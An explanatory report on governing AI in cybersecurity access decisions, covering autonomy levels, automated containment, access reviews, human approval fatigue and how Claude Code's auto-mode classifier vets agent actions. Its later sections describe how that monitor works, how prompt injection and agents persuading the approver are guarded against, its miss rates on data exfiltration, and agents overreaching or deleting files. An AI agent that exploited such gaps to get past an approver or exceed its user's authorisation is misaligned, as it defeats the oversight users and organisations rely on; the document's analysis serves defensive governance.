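# AI in cybersecurity operations: when autonomous access decisions could be trusted, and how to govern them

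## What is an access decision, and what would full autonomy mean?

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may use which systems and data. An access decision is a choice to grant, deny, keep or remove permission for a person, program or AI agent to use a resource, such as a database, a file, a printer or the power to create new accounts. Each permission they hold is called an entitlement. A large organisation makes thousands of access decisions a day. Software makes many of them by applying rules that people wrote, and managers and system owners make the ones that need some thought.

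AI models can now do part of that thinking. In a 2026 article for the security association ISC2, Aadithya Francis, an engineer with 20 years in access management, asked whether AI should grant or deny access without human oversight. He answered that for now it should only advise. The answer depends largely on which decision is involved and what the human stops doing.

### One request from start to finish

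Suppose a customer support employee asks for two weeks of read access to the company's customer database to find out why a batch of refunds failed. She signs in and files the request under her own account. Signing in establishes who she is (authentication), and the rest of the process determines whether she may read the database (authorisation).

A software component called the policy decision point first checks the request against company policy and returns a yes or a no. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a design guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists information this component can use, including the employee's identity record, the state of her laptop (such as whether it has the current security patches), activity logs and reports of new attacks. "Zero trust" is the principle that a request should not be trusted merely because it comes from inside the company's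 own network.

Checking the request against policy can confirm that she works in support and has taken the privacy training. It is much less help in deciding whether the refund problem justifies opening customer records, or whether a copy without names would do just as well. So the request goes to a person, the database's owner. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of protective measures, tells organisations to name the people who must approve new accounts and to consider intended use when authorising access. The owner approves the request, and the company records a new entitlement that gives her read-only access to the database for 14 days.

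No connection has opened yet. When she tries to connect on Tuesday, her attempt reaches the policy enforcement point, the component that carries out the decision by opening or blocking the connection. In a similar NIST example, an employee uses a company laptop to reach a human resources database. A small program on the laptop passes the attempt to the decision point. If the decision point approves the attempt, it sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The database communicates only with that gateway. The channel closes when the user finishes, or earlier if the session times out or the user fails a repeat identity check. In NIST's airport analogy, everyone past the security checkpoint counts as trusted, so the area behind each checkpoint should be as small as possible.

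Decision points and enforcement points often come from different vendors, so they need a common format. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) is a finished standard that defines one. Each query names a subject, an action and a resource, and may add context such as the time or location. In this example, those would be her account, "read", the customer database and Tuesday at 10:15. The answer is true or false, and it defaults to false if an error occurs while evaluating an individual query. A refusal can include an explanation, with different wording for her and for an administrator, or a requirement for stronger proof of identity.

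The decision point logs each answer. After 14 days, the entitlement expires automatically. NIST recommends the same automatic cut-off for temporary accounts because a preset period works more consistently than waiting until it is convenient for an administrator. When entitlements don't expire, people accumulate them as they change jobs.

This story contains two different decisions about the same database. The owner approved her access once, after reading a reason, and each time she connects, the decision point checks whether that approval still stands. "Automating access decisions" could refer to either, and the repeated check has long been automatic.

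### The rules a decision has to respect

Role-based rules attach permissions to jobs. Everyone with the role "refunds analyst" may read the refunds table, so a new analyst gets that access with the role. Attribute-based rules depend on facts about the person, the resource and the circumstances, so a company can require a support job, recent privacy training and a company laptop together. Roles are simpler to manage until exceptions accumulate and administrators end up creating a new role for every odd combination.

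Least privilege is the rule that each account holds only the access its work requires. NIST's definition of *least privilege* covers both people and programs acting for them, which matters when AI agents are involved. In the example, this rule is why the employee gets read-only access for two weeks.

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or system can complete a sensitive process alone. NIST's *Separation of Duty (SOD)* glossary entry uses payroll as its example: whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. The support employee cannot approve her own request for the same reason. NIST adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audits of it. A company that let one AI system grant entitlements and then audit its own grants would break that rule, even if every grant were sensible. Violations can also span several applications,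 so a person or system that makes access decisions while seeing only one application will miss some of them.

### Five kinds of access decision

The kind of access decision most people picture is granting an entitlement on request, as the database owner did. The person deciding usually has time to ask a question or two, and if nobody answers the request, access is not granted.

An access review is a periodic check in which a manager or owner confirms or removes existing entitlements, because they may no longer be needed. If the support employee's access had no end date, a review would be the company's chance to catch it. But if the reviewer does nothing, or approves everything, the access continues.

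Sign-in decisions take seconds. The system can let the person in, refuse, or ask for further proof, such as a code from a hardware key. The system can repeat the check during a session. NIST lists elapsed time, a request for a new resource and unusual activity as possible triggers.

Containment means cutting off an account or machine to stop a suspected attack. It is commonly the job of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. If the support employee's account began copying the entire customer table at three in the morning, someone would have to decide whether to disable it without knowing whether she or a thief was using it. NIST tells organisations to set a time limit for disabling the accounts of people who pose a significant risk, and also calls for close coordination among system administrators, legal staff,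 human resources managers and authorising officials. Doing both seems very difficult when an attack takes minutes.

The newest kind of access decision is whether to allow a single action by an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools. If the support employee asks an agent to investigate the refunds for her, it might query the database, then try to export a table and email the result to a payment provider. A person or a system has to allow or refuse each step. The employee's own entitlement covers only the query, because permission to read customer data doesn't include permission to send it elsewhere.

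Standards for this are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper, asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". It also asks how to handle an agent that combines data from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any of its parts and the system would have to work out whether the user may see it. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, has released a summary of the replies and is taking further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page.

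AI can play two roles in an access decision. It can request access, as the agent does here, or it can decide whether to grant it. The decider could also be a written rule or the employee herself. If it is a separate AI model, text that misleads the agent may also mislead the model checking it.

### Five levels of autonomy

A five-level scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, describes how much an AI system may do without a person.

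| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Decide and act |
| Advisory | Recommends | Decide and act, with the recommendation in front of them |
| Supervised | Carries out the action once approved | Approve each action before it takes effect |
| Conditional | Acts alone within set limits | Handle whatever falls outside the limits |
| Independent | Acts alone | Audit afterwards |

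Full autonomy means the independent level, at which no person approves the decision before it takes effect, so the database owner has no chance to refuse access beforehand. People still write the policy, audit the results and remain accountable for them.

The largest transfer of authority comes earlier, between supervised and conditional autonomy, because conditional autonomy is the first level at which a decision can take effect before anyone has seen it. An AI system with conditional autonomy might grant requests for brief, read-only access to harmless data but still send the request for the customer database to the database's owner, whereas a system with independent autonomy would decide that request itself.

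A level of autonomy applies to one kind of decision, and often to only some decisions of that kind. The same company could reasonably run sign-ins at the independent level and keep grants of administrator privileges at the advisory level, even if one product handles both. So whether a company uses autonomous access control has no useful yes-or-no answer.

### Fixed rules and judgement

When software expires a 14-day entitlement or refuses a wrong password, it applies a decision that a person made in advance by writing the rule. No person approves each case, so by a loose reading of that table, full autonomy arrived decades ago. But anyone who knows the rule and the facts can predict the decision before the request arrives, and if the decision is bad, somebody can find the faulty line and fix it.

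An AI model may instead read "I need to find out why a batch of refunds failed" and decide whether that is a good enough reason to grant access. Nobody settled that case beforehand. The model may treat two similar explanations differently, and nobody can predict its decision by reading the company's policy. The question of trust that matters for autonomy arises only in such cases, where someone has to decide whether to rely on a judgement that nobody has checked in advance.

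The security field has a demanding standard for the fixed kind, the "reference monitor", which NIST describes as an enforcement mechanism that is tamperproof, runs on every request and is small enough to analyze and test completely. A large language model can't meet this standard because the range of text it might receive is effectively endless, so nobody can test it completely. But NIST also notes that one system can make decisions while another enforces them. An AI model could therefore make access decisions while a small, testable enforcement point holds it to hard limits, such as never opening a connection after an entitlement's end date.

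The new standard would make such a swap technically easy. Gazitt and colleagues leave the inner workings of the decision point out of scope so that the decision point and the enforcement point can each change without disturbing the other. A company could replace its rule engine with an AI model, and the enforcement point would still receive true or false. This separation is good engineering, but the interface offers no protection if the model makes worse decisions than the rule engine did.

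The line between rules and judgement sometimes blurs. Some sign-in systems compare a statistical risk score with a fixed threshold, so the score is a judgement and the threshold is a rule. A company with thousands of overlapping roles may also find the results of its own rules nearly as hard to predict as a model's, though someone with enough patience can still trace how a rule led to its result.

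### Wrong grants and wrong denials

An access decision can go wrong in two ways. A wrong grant allows access that should have been refused or removed, and a wrong denial refuses or removes access that should have been allowed.

If the company wrongly denies the support employee access, she knows at once and complains, and somebody looks again. In the meantime, some work is lost and customers wait longer for refunds. She has no reason to object to a wrong approval, because it gives her what she asked for. Most wrong approvals do no harm. But she could misuse the data, or an attacker could take over her account and copy every record it can reach, and removing the entitlement afterwards would not undo the copying.

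The decider should grant a request only when granting would do less expected damage than refusing. Let *p* be the probability that the request deserves refusal, *G* the average damage from a wrong grant and *D* the damage from a wrong denial. The expected damage is *p* × *G* from granting and (1 − *p*) × *D* from refusing, so granting is the better choice only when *p* is below *D* / (*D* + *G*). If a wrong grant does 99 times as much damage as a wrong denial, the decider should grant only when *p* is below 1%. Most companies have too little experience to estimate *G*, because it averages many harmless cases and a few disastrous ones.

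Wrong denials are noticed more often than wrong grants, which also distorts the company's record of errors. Suppose 10,000 decisions include 100 wrong denials and 100 wrong grants. If staff complain about 90 of the denials and someone happens to notice five of the grants, the company counts 95 errors instead of 200, and nearly all of those 95 are denials. An AI system tuned on those complaints would learn to grant access more often, which would lower its measured error rate.

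The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of decision. In containment, a wrong denial cuts off a legitimate account or a healthy machine, and if that machine processes the company's payments, the damage starts immediately. In an access review, a wrong removal may go unnoticed until a quarterly job fails months later. Some wrong denials are never discovered because the employee gives up or borrows a colleague's login, which creates a new security problem.

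## Which access decisions do machines already make?

In products on sale in late 2026, software decides whether to allow most sign-ins and cuts off many suspected attackers without human approval. In access reviews, it mostly makes recommendations. When it grants a new entitlement without an approver, it usually follows a rule that a person wrote. Companies have been much quicker to let machines remove access than to let them grant more.

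### Sign-ins and open sessions

Suppose the support employee signs in from a hotel abroad. An identity service such as Microsoft's Entra ID compares the attempt with its records about her, such as the places and devices she normally uses and whether her password has appeared among stolen ones. A statistical model turns those signals into a risk level. The service then applies the response an administrator has already chosen for that level, without anyone at the company reviewing her attempt. It might ask for a code from her hardware key if the risk is medium and refuse the sign-in if the risk is high.

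Entra can also restore access without a call to the help desk, by having a user whose account looks risky prove who she is. In April 2026 Microsoft made this generally available for people who sign in without passwords. The software grants access automatically, but only access that somebody approved earlier. A wrong refusal usually delays the user by a minute or two, although in April 2025 Entra wrongly locked out users at many companies at once.

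Session revocation ends the access of someone who has already signed in. When an employee signs in, her browser receives a token, a digital pass that it presents with each request. Disabling her account stops new sign-ins, but existing tokens may keep working until they expire, often for an hour or so. Revocation cancels them early. A fixed rule normally triggers it after an event such as a password reset or a jump in her risk level, though an administrator can also trigger it by hand. Applications that support revocation then refuse the token and send her back to the sign-in page.

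### Automatic containment

Containment requires more judgement, because the software has to decide whether an attack is happening and which accounts the attacker controls. According to Microsoft's documentation, its security product Defender does this with a feature called automatic attack disruption. The feature links warning signs from laptops, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the accounts and machines the attacker is using and disables or isolates them. Its models include neural networks, decision trees and small language models.

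The security team learns of the action afterwards from a yellow banner on the incident page and can undo it. Administrators can exempt particular accounts and devices, though Microsoft advises against it. This is an example of conditional autonomy.

Microsoft has published the timeline of one attack, on the direct-selling company QNET. A user opened a malicious file, which fetched more code from the attacker. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. Microsoft Defender spent the next 102 seconds connecting the alerts and choosing a response, and by 09:25:28 it had cut the machine off from everything except security services. The response took 128 seconds from the first alert and involved no analyst, but the user had opened the file some time before that alert. This is also a single case, which Microsoft chose. Such automatic isolation works only on workstations and expires after a set time,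 so if it were a mistake, one person would normally lose some hours of work.

Defender is unusual in having a published accuracy figure. Microsoft says its containment detectors have a precision of 99% or higher, so at least 99 of every 100 detections should be real attacks. To measure this, Microsoft labels detections from customers' live systems as true or false, using the output of machine-learning models, evidence from other parts of Defender and experts' classification of incidents. It tests new detectors in audit mode, then releases them gradually.

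The figure deserves some caution because Microsoft is grading its own product, partly with the help of other models, and gives no sample size. Precision also leaves out the attacks that Defender missed. Companies care about accounts, but precision counts detections, so Defender could be right that an attack is under way and still disable the accounts of several people who have nothing to do with it. The trackr.live security blog post *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* adds that the rate of false alarms at any one company depends on what its staff normally do, so Microsoft cannot guarantee that rate. A company where administrators often work in unusual ways at unusual hours could have a much higher rate than average.

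Another Microsoft tool scored much lower when customers did the grading. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that looks for signs of attack that other detectors have missed and reports them to analysts. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts, and 80.1% were correct. For alerts about an attacker's first entry, the stage at which containment would help most, 72.9% were correct. The two products do different jobs and had different graders, so the gap between 80% and 99% is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why some tools act on their own and others only advise. An analyst can discard one false alert in five without much trouble. If the software had disabled an account after each alert, about one in five of those actions would have been a mistake. Some of the false alarms came from ordinary administrative work,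 so the software could have locked out administrators, whose access a company most needs during an attack.

Other vendors sell similar products. In July 2026, Blackpoint launched an AI agent to contain what it classifies as high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Attackers could also target such tools. In a laboratory test described in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), a simulated attack caused Defender to disable every account on the network.

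### Advice in access reviews

In September 2025 Microsoft released a trial version of the Access Review Agent, which recommended whether people should keep their entitlements. Bawa (2025), in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, wrote that it was meant to help reviewers who approve everything because they face long lists with little context. Microsoft later set 27 March 2026 as the date for removing the trial version, citing customer feedback, and said there would be no general release. By 1 April it had deleted the agent's manual pages, according to the edit log *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026). The agent is still a useful example because Microsoft documented in some detail what the software did and what it left to people.

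Once a day, the agent looked for reviews that an administrator had assigned to it. For each person on the list it checked seven signals:

- whether the person had signed in
- how close the person was, in the organisation, to others with the same access
- whether the account was still enabled
- whether the person's employment had ended
- whether the person had changed jobs in the past 30 days
- what reviewers had decided in earlier rounds
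- for some kinds of access, who had requested and approved it

A fixed scoring formula turned these signals into a recommendation to approve or deny. A language model was used only after that, to write a short justification and answer the reviewer's questions in a chat window. The reviewer made the decision, and the system recorded it under the reviewer's identity. The agent had permission only to read review data and save its recommendations, so a bad recommendation could not remove anyone's access unless a person accepted it.

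By Microsoft's own description, the agent's language model explained a score it did not help calculate, although Bawa wrote that the agent applied "human-like reasoning". This design had the advantage that the same facts always gave the same recommendation, but it is also risky because a fluent paragraph can make a crude score look like a considered opinion.

Microsoft also excluded the hardest cases. The agent did not support reviews of administrator roles or of groups that confer temporary privileges, and could not handle a review with more than 35 decisions. These limits still applied when Microsoft withdrew the agent. The limit on administrator roles seems prudent. The size limit is more awkward, because reviewers get tired on long lists and most need help with them.

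Tony Redmond, who has written about Microsoft's products for decades, thought the agent used far too little of the available data. In Practical 365's *Agents Should Use All Available Data*, he pointed out that many companies label groups by sensitivity, and that the agent appeared to ignore a group's settings on outside guests. It also ignored logs of who edits files or posts messages in a group, and relied on cruder signs of activity such as the last sign-in. Redmond objected to the price too. At the rates he quotes, a review with 20 decisions would cost about $18 in computing, or 90 cents a decision.

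I would put Redmond's criticism slightly differently.

He wrote that the agent relied only on information used in manual reviews, yet Microsoft says that reviewers can't normally see some of its signals, such as employment records. The larger gap is that every signal on his list and Microsoft's concerns activity or status. An employee can use a database every day even though she no longer needs it for her job, and her manager is more likely to know that than a log is to show it.

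Entra still offers two simpler recommendations. The first is to deny anyone who has not signed in for 30 days. The second is based on the organisation chart. The software calculates a person's average distance on the chart from the other members of a group and recommends denying those who are far away. In Microsoft's example, Phil works in the personal care division of a cosmetics company and everyone else in his group works in the cosmetics division, so the software recommends denying him. The chart doesn't show whether he is an intruder or the one person who links the two divisions.

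These recommendations can take effect without anyone approving them. When an administrator sets up a review, Microsoft lets them choose what happens if the reviewers don't respond: leave access unchanged, remove it, approve it or "take recommendations". If the administrator chooses "take recommendations" and also turns on automatic application of results, the system applies its own recommendations when reviewers miss the deadline. Microsoft warns that everyone could lose access to the resource this way.

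The inactivity test is especially likely to wrongly flag guests from other companies, because they can follow a group's discussions by email without ever signing in. *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2023) calls the test a "blunt instrument" for this reason. If the reviewer is on holiday, such a guest could lose her membership. Under the harshest setting, Entra would block her from signing in for 30 days and then delete her account.

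### Automatic approval

Automatic approval of new requests mostly relies on fixed rules. Suppose the support employee asks for a set of practice data with no real customers in it. The software checks her department and training, confirms that the new access would not break separation of duties, and grants it for 14 days. People write the policy, label the practice data "low-risk" in advance, and ideally review the results later.

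Organizations still usually handle requests for sensitive data by adding human approvers. In an example from Microsoft documentation quoted in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, access to confidential customer data could require approval from a manager, a department lead or resource owner, and a security risk officer.

AI judgement has gone further in approving the actions of AI agents, which can make requests every few seconds. For example, in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an AI model decides whether the agent may take an action. Each approval covers one step in a task, and the agent's existing entitlements still limit what that step can reach.

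### Why containment came first

Machines make some access decisions partly because analysts have little time to act. In an early post about attack disruption, Microsoft said it had analyzed dozens of ransomware cases and found that analysts have less than 20 minutes to respond once an attacker starts deploying the ransomware.

Automating containment also differs from automating access grants in what happens when nobody responds. If an attack alert goes unanswered, the attacker stays in the system, so automated containment replaces a dangerous default. The default that automated grants replace is already safe, because an unanswered request gives no one access.

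Containment is also easier to undo than granting access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a government guide, advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to narrow, preapproved and reversible ones. Disabling one account for an hour comes close to meeting those conditions, unlike opening a customer database.

Finally, vendors get more feedback on containment than on automatic grants. After Defender disables an account, the employee complains or an analyst investigates, which often reveals whether the decision was right. Few wrong grants come to light, so a vendor would struggle to collect the data needed to publish a precision figure for automatic grants.

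### The argument from attack speed

The most common argument for letting AI act alone is that attackers now move faster than people can respond. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) compiles most of the figures below, and *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (Pogorelec, 2026) provides the one from Elastic.

| Company | What it timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
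| CrowdStrike | Spread from the first machine to another | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest |
| Palo Alto Networks (Unit 42) | First entry to data theft, in the fastest cases | 72 minutes |
| Elastic | Logging in with stolen credentials | 8 minutes on average |
| Amazon | An AI agent's full attack on a decoy system | 12 minutes 42 seconds |
| Mandiant | Handover of access from one criminal group to another | 22 seconds (median) |

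All of these companies sell security products or services, as does Microsoft. According to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026), the company's annual security report said in October 2026 that AI had cut the time attackers need after a break-in from days to minutes, and that defenders must invest in AI-based defences. The companies' commercial interest doesn't make their figures wrong, but the figures measure different things and the most dramatic ones need context. Mandiant's 22 seconds, for example, is partly the result of the first group installing the second group's tools before the handover.

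The trend in CrowdStrike's average is more informative because the company has reported the same measure for years. The average fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in the 2018 report to 48 minutes in the 2025 report and 29 minutes in the 2026 report. CrowdStrike's president says there is "no gap left to measure", and the company is now moving away from the measure.

Rapid7 reports that human operators still drive most of the attacks it tracks, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) concludes that AI has not fundamentally changed practical defence. But a human attacker can spread through a network in less than half an hour, so the case for fast containment does not depend on attackers using AI.

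Columbus reports that the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit outside the industry, published its response times after AI agents attacked it in September 2026. It detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin responding and needed another nine hours to contain it. A company with a staffed security operations center should do much better. But the delay came from assembling people and making a plan as well as from approvals, so a prepared rule for cutting off the affected system might have helped as much as an AI model.

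The speed of attacks is therefore a good reason to automate containment. In the earlier formula, a faster attack increases the damage from leaving access in place, which justifies cutting off an account on weaker evidence. Any particular product may still be too inaccurate to make that decision.

The speed of attacks is a much weaker reason to automate removal in access reviews. A forgotten entitlement may have existed for months, and a manager can usually take another day to decide whether to remove it. Fast attacks do make it more important to remove such entitlements before an intruder arrives. In Microsoft's report, the people who test the company's defences by attacking them blame "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", and say that most of what they exploit has nothing to do with AI.

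Attack speed is a reason against granting access automatically, because the requester may be the attacker, and an automatic approver would respond to an attacker as quickly as to anyone else. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour. Suppose an attacker's agent used each command to request access with a slightly different excuse, and the approving model wrongly accepted one request in 200. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed within the hour would be over 99.9%. Limiting the agent to five requests would reduce that chance to about 2.5%, which suggests that a cap on requests could matter more than a modest improvement in the model.

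Granting access quickly matters in one situation, when a defender needs extra access to stop an attack. An analyst who has to wait until morning for administrator rights on an infected server gives the attacker more time. But a company can prepare by creating emergency accounts and raising an alarm whenever somebody uses one. It does not need a model to judge an overnight request that may come from the intruder.

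## How well do human approvers do, and can software do better?

An AI system that takes over access decisions should do at least as well as the people it replaces. Researchers have measured human approvers mainly in access reviews and in responses to the prompts that AI coding agents show before they act. In both settings, people approve nearly everything. In a large test in August 2026, software stopped far more dangerous actions than people did, but that test is a poor guide to how well a database owner judges an access request.

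### Rubber-stamping in access reviews

A 2021 study by Sebastian Groll, Kern and others examined one access review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers to check 71,464 entitlements, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9%, removed 1.2% and made no decision on the rest. *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, Kern's 2026 dissertation on identity and access management, reprints the study.

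Specialists doubt that a removal rate that low means nearly all the access was justified. For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten of them what share of entitlements is excessive at mid-sized and large organisations, and the average answer was 22.8%. If that held at the European company, its reviewers removed at most one in 18 excessive entitlements. The estimate is a guess, mostly from people who sell advice or software for this problem, and a company that reviews access every three months may have less excess than most. But even if the true share were only a quarter of the estimate, the reviewers would have missed more than three-quarters of the excessive entitlements.

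Groll's team also found specific mistakes. They trained a model on each reviewer's decisions, then had the other reviewers' models vote on every entitlement the first reviewer had kept. For one large application, the votes flagged 33 approvals as suspicious, and experts confirmed that 30 of them were wrong. The team set a strict threshold to get a list short enough to check by hand, so there were probably many more wrong approvals.

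Some of those reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too fast, while others lacked information they needed. For example, a manager had marked two employees' access for removal because they had left the company, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left kept four of their other entitlements. An automatic feed from the personnel system would have helped the administrator, though more careful reading would not have.

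Reviewers also have reasons to lean towards approving access. A wrong approval is harder to notice than a wrong removal, and Baumer and colleagues point out that everyone who approved the same access earlier shares the blame. One specialist told them about a company that required a written note with each decision, where a reviewer typed question marks into every box.

When Baumer and colleagues removed those pressures, people still kept too many entitlements. The researchers gave 102 students a fictional marketing department with 160 entitlements, exactly half of them excessive, and a one-page document with everything needed to tell which. Students who started with a blank form kept 57.8% of the entitlements. That works out at roughly 19 of the 80 excessive entitlements wrongly kept, about a quarter, and eight of the 80 legitimate ones wrongly removed. Spending longer on the task didn't help,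 although the six students who finished in six minutes or less did much worse than the others.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. It matters most at the advisory and supervised levels of autonomy, where the person is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

Baumer and colleagues asked students to decide which entitlements to keep or remove. They preselected "keep" for every entitlement in one group and "remove" in another, and students could change any answer. Preselecting "keep" barely changed the share of entitlements students kept, perhaps because people already tend to keep them. Preselecting "remove" lowered that share to 51.8%, but the extra removals included legitimate access, and overall accuracy did not improve.

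The team then sorted the decisions by whether the preselected answer was right. Of the entitlements that survived the review, 17.8% were excessive when the preselection was right and 23.8% when it was wrong, compared with 21.0% for students who had no preselection. Wrong advice therefore made the reviews somewhat worse, but people overruled most of it.

I doubt this result carries over to advice from a good AI model. Every box had the same preselection, so students had no reason to believe it. Advice that is usually right and comes with a fluent explanation, as the advice from Microsoft's withdrawn Access Review Agent did, may be much harder to overrule. The specialists in the study worried that reviewers who trusted a recommendation would stop thinking, so a flaw in the recommendation would become a systematic error. Two students did accept the preselected answer all 160 times.

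Automation bias also makes an AI adviser hard to assess. If reviewers accept 95% of its recommendations, the adviser may be very good, or the reviewers may be accepting the recommendations without reading them.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than access reviews do. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, which could mean dozens or hundreds of questions a day. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users checked them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they do object when a question is big enough to think about.

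A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Without an AI approver, these users would often have had nobody checking what they allowed to run.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully review the code that agents write, so their care with code didn't carry over to approving actions. Knowing the risks didn't help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after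 the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear more stories and approve more actions.

Developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions, such as reading passwords or changing live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that such comparisons give people something concrete to check, which permission prompts often don't provide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and concludes that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

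Past approvals are therefore risky material for training an AI approver. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Groll's team had a related problem in the access review. The first version of their vote among models approved almost everything, largely because the reviewers had. It became useful only after the team gave more weight to models with relevant experience.

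### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is Anthropic's replacement for most of these prompts. The approver is a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". This is conditional autonomy, since some cases still go back to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of checks:

1. Fixed rules come first. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as searching files, and applies the user's own permission rules. It sets aside any rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
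2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without the classifier, because the user can normally inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier's first stage, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them (an attack called prompt injection). Without those contents, the classifier can't check some details of an action. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made the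 number up. A separate filter scans incoming content and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

More than 20 default rules describe what to block, including mass deletion, switching off logs and changing shared systems. The classifier then checks for exceptions and for the user's authorisation, which it is supposed to interpret narrowly. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

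Some blocks, such as the one on sending code or secrets to an outside destination, are hard denials, which the user can't override by asking. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials. Hard denials are still weaker than the fixed limits of an ordinary enforcement point, because a model first has to recognise that an action belongs to the forbidden category.

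After a block, Claude normally looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if no user is available. These limits prevent an agent from trying variations of a blocked action until one gets through.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command did not run either way. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

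The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures for the overlap give the full picture:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As the middle column shows, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers caught only six of them, or 5%. If both had checked every command, and either could block it, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. So keeping a human in the loop as a backup would have achieved almost nothing here, at least with humans who were also answering all the routine prompts. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better, but Anthropic didn't test that.

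Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who clicked fastest may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% score is typical of human approvers. The testers were not protecting their own systems. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and is more likely to know what the command would destroy. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The commands were also probably easy for the classifier, which checks whether an action fits the user's request, because they were clearly dangerous and had nothing to do with the task. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked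 everything would have scored 100%.

A smaller independent study produced a very different result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked roughly 60% of the seven, and automated review by a model blocked about 54%, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. People who wrote their own rules in advance blocked only about 40%, mainly because most of their rules told the agent to ask for approval, which they then gave.

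Yan's participants had just practised on examples, and more than a third of the actions they saw were bad. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many harmless ones, which is closer to real work. People seem to judge reasonably well when they review few actions and many are bad, but poorly when they have learned to expect no bad ones. Most access reviews are more like the second case.

### Other tests of auto mode

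The classifier looks worse in Anthropic's earlier engineering evaluation than in the experiment, and I think the evaluation is more informative. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

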